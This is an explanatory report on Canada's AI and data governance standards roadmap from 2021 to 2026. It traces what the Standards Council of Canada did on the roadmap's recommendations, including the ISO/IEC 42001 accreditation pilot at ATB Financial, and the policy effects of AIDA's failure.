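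In Canada, the strongest form of this objection came from First Nations. The white paper says that from their perspective, AI standards mean little until governments resolve who has authority over Indigenous data. Standards usually address how people build and use a system, but the harm may begin earlier, when someone collects data without the nation's consent and trains a model on it. In support, the paper cites a December 2022 article by law professors John Borrows and Lisa Austin, *The Digital Charter Implementation Act Ignores Indigenous Data Sovereignty*. As the title shows, the complaint also applied to the bill, so passing AIDA would not have settled it. The institute acknowledges that it gathered only First Nations views, not those of Inuit or Métis people.

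Supporters of standards reply that legislatures cannot write technical rules fast enough and that companies need common rules across borders. Governments with very different approaches to AI law, including those of the EU, Britain and China, planned to use standards or other forms of independent checking. International committees also give Canada a vote, which it does not have on EU or Chinese laws. Gillian Hadfield, director of the Schwartz Reisman Institute, called standards "a crucial piece of the AI regulatory puzzle" in the institute's announcement of the paper.

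The supporters are right about technical detail, and ATB's trial provides some evidence for their view. Cathy Cobey of EY, the firm that assessed the bank, said the work showed where the draft standard was unclear or incomplete, and SCC passed the comments to the international committee in time for it to use them. A parliamentary committee would struggle to do that. But the supporters' argument depends on someone else deciding which harms are unacceptable, who must comply and what happens if they refuse. The institute accepts this, at least in part, when it says standards alone are no cure-all. The roadmap's "soft law" argument has the same limit, because a voluntary standard cannot create a legal right where none exists.

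### The voluntary code and the end of the bill

In September 2023, while Parliament was studying AIDA, the government published a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop or manage advanced generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. Signatories promised to assess risks, test for bias, tell people when they were dealing with AI and keep humans involved in oversight. They also agreed to contribute to the development and use of standards. The code was meant to cover the period before AIDA took effect.

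The proposed AI law died with Bill C-27 when Parliament was prorogued on January 6, 2025, while a House of Commons committee was still studying the bill. Two months later, the Government of Canada's *Canada moves toward safe and responsible artificial intelligence* (2025) reported that the code had 46 signatories. It also announced an advisory group on AI safety under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and cited the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, launched in November 2024. These bodies could study risks and give advice but had no power to make a company follow a standard.

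In June 2025 Evan Solomon, Canada's first minister for AI, said the government would not bring AIDA back in its old form. The government did return to the privacy side of Bill C-27 by introducing Bill C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada*. The 2026 national AI strategy promised to renew SCC's funding for AI standards.

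Companies still had some reasons to use standards. A customer could require certification in a contract, and exporters had to consider foreign laws. Canadian privacy and human rights laws still applied to companies that used AI. In July 2025 a law firm's guide, Mondaq's *Voluntary standards for responsible AI governance*, directed Canadian organizations to ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's risk framework, and the government's code.

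But the standards had lost their most likely route to becoming compulsory. With AIDA in force, the government could have cited a standard on bias testing in a regulation, and a lender that ignored it would have risked an audit or a fine. Without the bill, the same lender can decide whether its system is risky enough to need testing, and it has no duty under a federal AI law to publish a description of the system or report serious harm. It is uncertain how much difference AIDA would have made to the standards, because the government had never said which ones it would use. The bill's failure also left Canada more dependent on other countries for its priorities. None of the three uses of AI in the white paper's table was included because of a Canadian law, and credit scoring was included partly because Europe had classed it as high risk.

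## What was done about the recommendations (2021 to 2026)

The roadmap ends with a commitment that the Standards Council of Canada and the Collaborative would write an action plan for all 35 recommendations within two years. Statistics Canada would help build a dashboard to show which gaps had closed, and work on a second version would start in 2021. The executive summary set a five-year period, until about June 2026, for carrying out the recommendations.

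SCC did a lot of work on AI and data standards between 2021 and 2026. But it did not report that work recommendation by recommendation, and some of the most important projects had started before the roadmap came out.

### The action plan, the dashboard and the second version

The action plan was due by June 2023. The Standards Council of Canada (SCC) set AI and data targets for 2023–24 and 2024–25, but they do not mention a single plan for all 35 recommendations, so the promised plan cannot be traced. The targets count "standardization strategies" instead. In 2023–24, SCC reported progress on all seven it had planned in response to the roadmap. Its 2024–25 annual report, *Growth and prosperity through standardization*, adds another 14, for a total of 21 out of a planned 65.

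SCC counts a strategy as started once it has a scope and an agreed work plan, which is far short of a published standard. The results tables do not name the strategies or match them to recommendations. The strategies' stated purpose also changed, from addressing the roadmap's recommendations in 2023–24 to supporting the Digital Charter and the national AI strategy a year later. Some of the later 14 strategies may therefore have been unrelated to the roadmap.

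The closest thing to the promised plan was an action plan for the digital economy priority of a separate strategy, the 2022 National Standards Strategy, which covers Canada's whole standards system. SCC had an approved version by March 2025, almost two years after the roadmap's deadline.

The dashboard cannot be traced either, because it is not among the AI and data targets for either year. The second version of the roadmap does not seem to have appeared. In its 2023–24 annual report, the Standards Council of Canada (SCC) was still directing the new AIDG Collaborative to the 2021 document, even though SCC had warned in that document that its survey of standards would be out of date as soon as it came out. Some subjects had also been left for the second version, including the surveillance of children in online learning.

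SCC almost certainly missed the five-year target. In March 2025, with 15 months left, 44 of the 65 strategies had yet to start, and one standard, ISO/IEC 42001, had taken about three years from approval to publication. SCC could have met the target only if "implemented" meant that work had begun.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the accreditation pilot

Recommendation 35 asked for standards such as ISO/IEC 42001. According to the Standards Council of Canada's *AI accreditation pilot lessons learned report* (2024), Canadian experts in SC 42 proposed that standard in 2020, the year before the roadmap came out. Hundreds of experts worked on it, and ISO and IEC published it in December 2023.

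Companies cannot get a certificate until there is a scheme for assessing them, and such schemes often arrive several years after the standard. SCC and ISED tried to avoid the delay by starting the pilot at ATB Financial, the Alberta bank, in 2022–23, while ISO/IEC 42001 was still a draft. EY acted as the certifier, and the Responsible AI Institute ran a separate assessment under its own scheme.

In EY's half of the pilot, ATB first used the federal government's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a tool that scores an algorithm on its intended use, its risks and the measures taken to reduce them. EY then turned the draft standard's requirements into specific controls and documents, and compared these with what the bank already did. ATB used the tool again afterward, and its score for reducing risk went up.

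The pilot is weak evidence that certification works. It covered one bank, ATB, with no comparison group. ATB did its own scoring, and the lessons report does not give the scores, although SCC offers a more detailed report on request. EY also helped ATB work towards compliance, which a certifier would not normally do. The evidence supports little more than the "potential link" SCC described between certification and better handling of AI risks.

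The Responsible AI Institute assessed a recommender system, which ATB chose because it directly affected customers. The institute removed or changed about five of its roughly 100 questions as a result. But it classed the system as low-risk and adjusted the required scores to match, so the pilot provides little evidence of how well the scheme would work for AI that decides who gets a loan.

ATB and EY had the most trouble working out whether they had found all of the bank's AI. It can be inside a supplier's product, an open-source tool or ordinary business software, and staff outside the usual technical teams may build their own models. An auditor cannot check how a company manages AI that the company does not know it has. ATB also found it hard to make sure that suppliers developed their systems responsibly.

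Participants disagreed about what words such as "organization" and "bias" meant in the draft. SCC passed this feedback to the international committee, but the committee could not include it in ISO/IEC 42001. In its annual report, SCC had credited feedback from the pilot with making the published standard easier to understand, but that could only be true of other comments.

The pilot was due to expand to more certifiers and AI users from 2024, according to the Responsible AI Institute's *SCC Launches Accreditation Pilot for AI Management Systems*. The lessons report, published in September 2024, covers only the original three organizations. SCC concluded that the standard still needed testing in other sectors and in companies of different sizes.

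### From the pilot to a working program

SCC launched its full accreditation program in early 2025. The annual report gives the date as February in the text and March in the results table. *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025), an article from SCC's communications staff, reported that MHM Advisory had become the first accredited certifier and that others had applied.

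To start the program sooner, SCC accredited MHM using a draft of ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for certifiers that audit AI management systems. ISO and IEC published the final version in 2025, and MHM then had to switch to it. Jose Costa, a principal at MHM, warned companies about cheap certificates from unaccredited certifiers. MHM has a commercial interest in this warning, but Costa is right that nobody independent has checked those certifiers.

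Sartoretto does not say how many organizations MHM had certified, so the program's effect is hard to judge. Sartoretto also acknowledges that ISO/IEC 42001 is deliberately general. For riskier uses of AI, SCC wants to pair it with sector-specific schemes that contain criteria an auditor can test, as the forestry and food industries already do.

Two more Canadian-led international projects won approval in 2024–25. One is a guide to the meaning and purpose of each requirement in ISO/IEC 42001, and the other is a standard on how to implement the requirements. Both respond to the kind of confusion that ATB and EY reported, and they are probably the best evidence that the pilot influenced international work.

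### Terminology, explainability and bias

The other AI recommendations depended heavily on SC 42, which has since published documents on all three subjects. ISO/IEC 22989, on AI concepts and terminology, came out in 2022. SCC hopes it will help clear up the confusion over definitions, though the pilot's participants were still arguing about the term "bias" after it was published.

When the roadmap came out, ISO and IEC were already preparing a technical report on bias, ISO/IEC TR 24027, which they published five months later, in November 2021. The report sets no requirements, so it only partly meets the recommendation.

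Canada also published a national standard on accessible and equitable AI in 2025. ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, released in June 2026, describes the standard as the first of its kind in the world. The standard is meant to find and remove barriers in AI systems before those barriers affect people, which covers part of the roadmap's recommendation on bias. ISED links the standard to the Accessible Canada Act, not to the roadmap.

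SCC accredited the standards arm of IEEE, an engineering association, in May 2024, so IEEE could also turn its work on algorithmic bias into a national standard.

In 2025, SC 42 produced ISO/IEC TS 6254 on explainability. It is a technical specification, which ISO and IEC use when a subject is not ready for a full standard. The pilot suggests why a single rule would be difficult, since ATB's team expected auditors to pay more attention to explainability in health care than in a bank's low-risk systems.

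The roadmap also recommended specifications for checking that AI systems work as intended. Olivier Blais, co-founder of Moov AI, served as project editor for two SC 42 specifications on evaluating AI quality and became chair of the Canadian mirror committee. SCC had recruited Blais at a trade show in 2019, so the origins of this work also predate the roadmap.

### The data recommendations

Digital identity is the clearest case of progress outside AI. The roadmap recommended common rules for issuing and using digital credentials. In May 2023, a technical specification was published on digital credentials and the services that issue and verify them, and SCC began a pilot to test how certifiers could check products against it. Twenty product developers and one certifier took part, and more than 110 people observed. SCC expected a full program within a few years.

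The roadmap recommended cybersecurity standards that work across sectors. SCC's main new cybersecurity program does not meet that recommendation because it applies only to the defence sector. Launched in March 2025 and modelled on an American defence department scheme, the program accredits organizations that check the cybersecurity of defence contractors.

National data governance standards come mainly from the Digital Governance Standards Institute (DGSI), whose catalogue includes standards from the CIO Strategy Council. DGSI published CAN/DGSI 100-7, on responsible data stewardship, in 2023 and revised it in 2026, according to the Digital Governance Council's *Revised National Standard Strengthens Guidance for Responsible Data Stewardship in Canada*. The CIO Strategy Council had published data governance standards before the roadmap, so the later ones may simply have continued its existing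 program.

Lexpert's *Digital Governance Standards Institute releases human research data governance standard* describes another DGSI standard, for research involving people. The standard sets out who is responsible for data at each stage of a study, and covers consent and tracing where data came from. Recommendation 7 was for a standard on the responsibilities of everyone who handles data. The DGSI standard covers those responsibilities in research, but not at, for example, a bank or a social media company.

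### The Hub and the toolbox

SCC and Statistics Canada launched the AI and Data Governance Standardization Hub in May 2025, according to AI Governance Tracker. SCC designed it as a single website where people could find standards, plain-language guidance and training materials. It is mainly for small companies, which may have nobody on staff who knows the field.

The Hub has the same two partners as the promised dashboard, but it can help a company find a standard on bias, whereas the dashboard would have shown whether the recommendation on bias was complete. The idea for the Hub may also have come from elsewhere, since in 2023 the Schwartz Reisman Institute had recommended looking at Britain's online hub.

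SCC also planned a Standardization Toolbox for 2026, with a starter kit for beginners and more advanced material for companies that already use ISO's quality management standard. The toolbox is meant to help organizations follow the six principles of the government's voluntary AI code, so it more likely came from the code than from the roadmap. It is unclear whether SCC had released the toolbox by December 2026.

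### Indigenous participation

SCC had accepted Firelight's advice to involve more Indigenous organizations, especially Métis and Inuit ones, in its later work. The National Standards Strategy later made stronger engagement with Indigenous peoples a priority, and the AIDG Collaborative included Indigenous organizations.

Those steps are progress, but they do not establish whether SCC did what it promised. A general reference to Indigenous members does not show whether any were Métis or Inuit, whether they had funding, or whether they changed a standard. SCC's AI and data targets for 2024–25 cover strategies and the accreditation program but not Indigenous participation.

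The 2026 national strategy raises the possibility of shared standards for training AI on Indigenous data. This is closer to what Firelight's participants had asked for, but the strategy's one specific action on Indigenous AI concerns culture and languages. The strategy promises support for Indigenous-led projects but does not specify who would write the data standards or have authority over them.

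### The promise of new money

SCC's original AI funding ran until March 2026. Three months later, the national strategy promised to renew it so that SCC could help shape international standards and support the testing and certification of AI. The strategy gives no amount or date for the renewal, although the same list of actions includes $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

Federal funding for SCC's AI program was already falling. SCC recognized $0.6 million less in the nine months to December 2025 than in the same period a year earlier, according to its *Quarterly Financial Performance* (2026). It attributed this to the expected funding schedule. SCC also had $9.7 million in reserve for its temporary programs, though the accounts do not show how much of that was for AI. SCC may have been able to continue for a while on money it already had, but it is unclear whether the new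 funding had arrived by December 2026.

The strategy also announced a Canada Trusted AI Certification program to help people identify trustworthy AI products. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not be enough, because it does not cover individual products. The Responsible AI Institute's half of the ATB pilot is a closer model, but it tested only one low-risk system.

### How much was due to the roadmap?

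The table lists what happened separately from any evidence connecting it to the recommendations, because a later standard on the same subject as a recommendation is not evidence that the recommendation caused it.

| Recommendation | Later action | Evidence of a link to the roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| AI management systems (35) | ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023; SCC accreditation program in 2025 | The roadmap endorsed the standard, but Canadians had already proposed it |
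| AI terminology (30) | ISO/IEC 22989 in 2022 | Same subject only |
| Explainability (33) | ISO/IEC TS 6254 in 2025 | Same subject only |
| Bias (34) | ISO/IEC TR 24027 in 2021; national standard on accessible and equitable AI in 2025 | The first was already in preparation; ISED ties the second to accessibility law |
| Identity management (22) | Technical specification and pilot in 2023 | Close match, but SCC reported it separately from its work on the roadmap |
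| Responsibilities for data (7) | DGSI standard for human research | Same subject, in one field |
| Not named | Seven SCC strategies in 2023–24 | Direct: SCC started them to address the roadmap's recommendations |

The roadmap's influence is hardest to judge in the case of the accreditation program. SCC built the program after the roadmap called for certifiable AI management standards, and SCC ran both projects. But the government had budgeted for AI standards and conformity assessment two months before the roadmap came out, and SCC already knew that ISO/IEC 42001 was coming, so it would probably have built the program without the roadmap.

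SCC explicitly attributed only the seven strategies in the table to the roadmap, but it reported less about them than about the other work listed. A list of their titles and the recommendation each one addressed would be better evidence of what was done about the recommendations than any comparison of dates and subjects.
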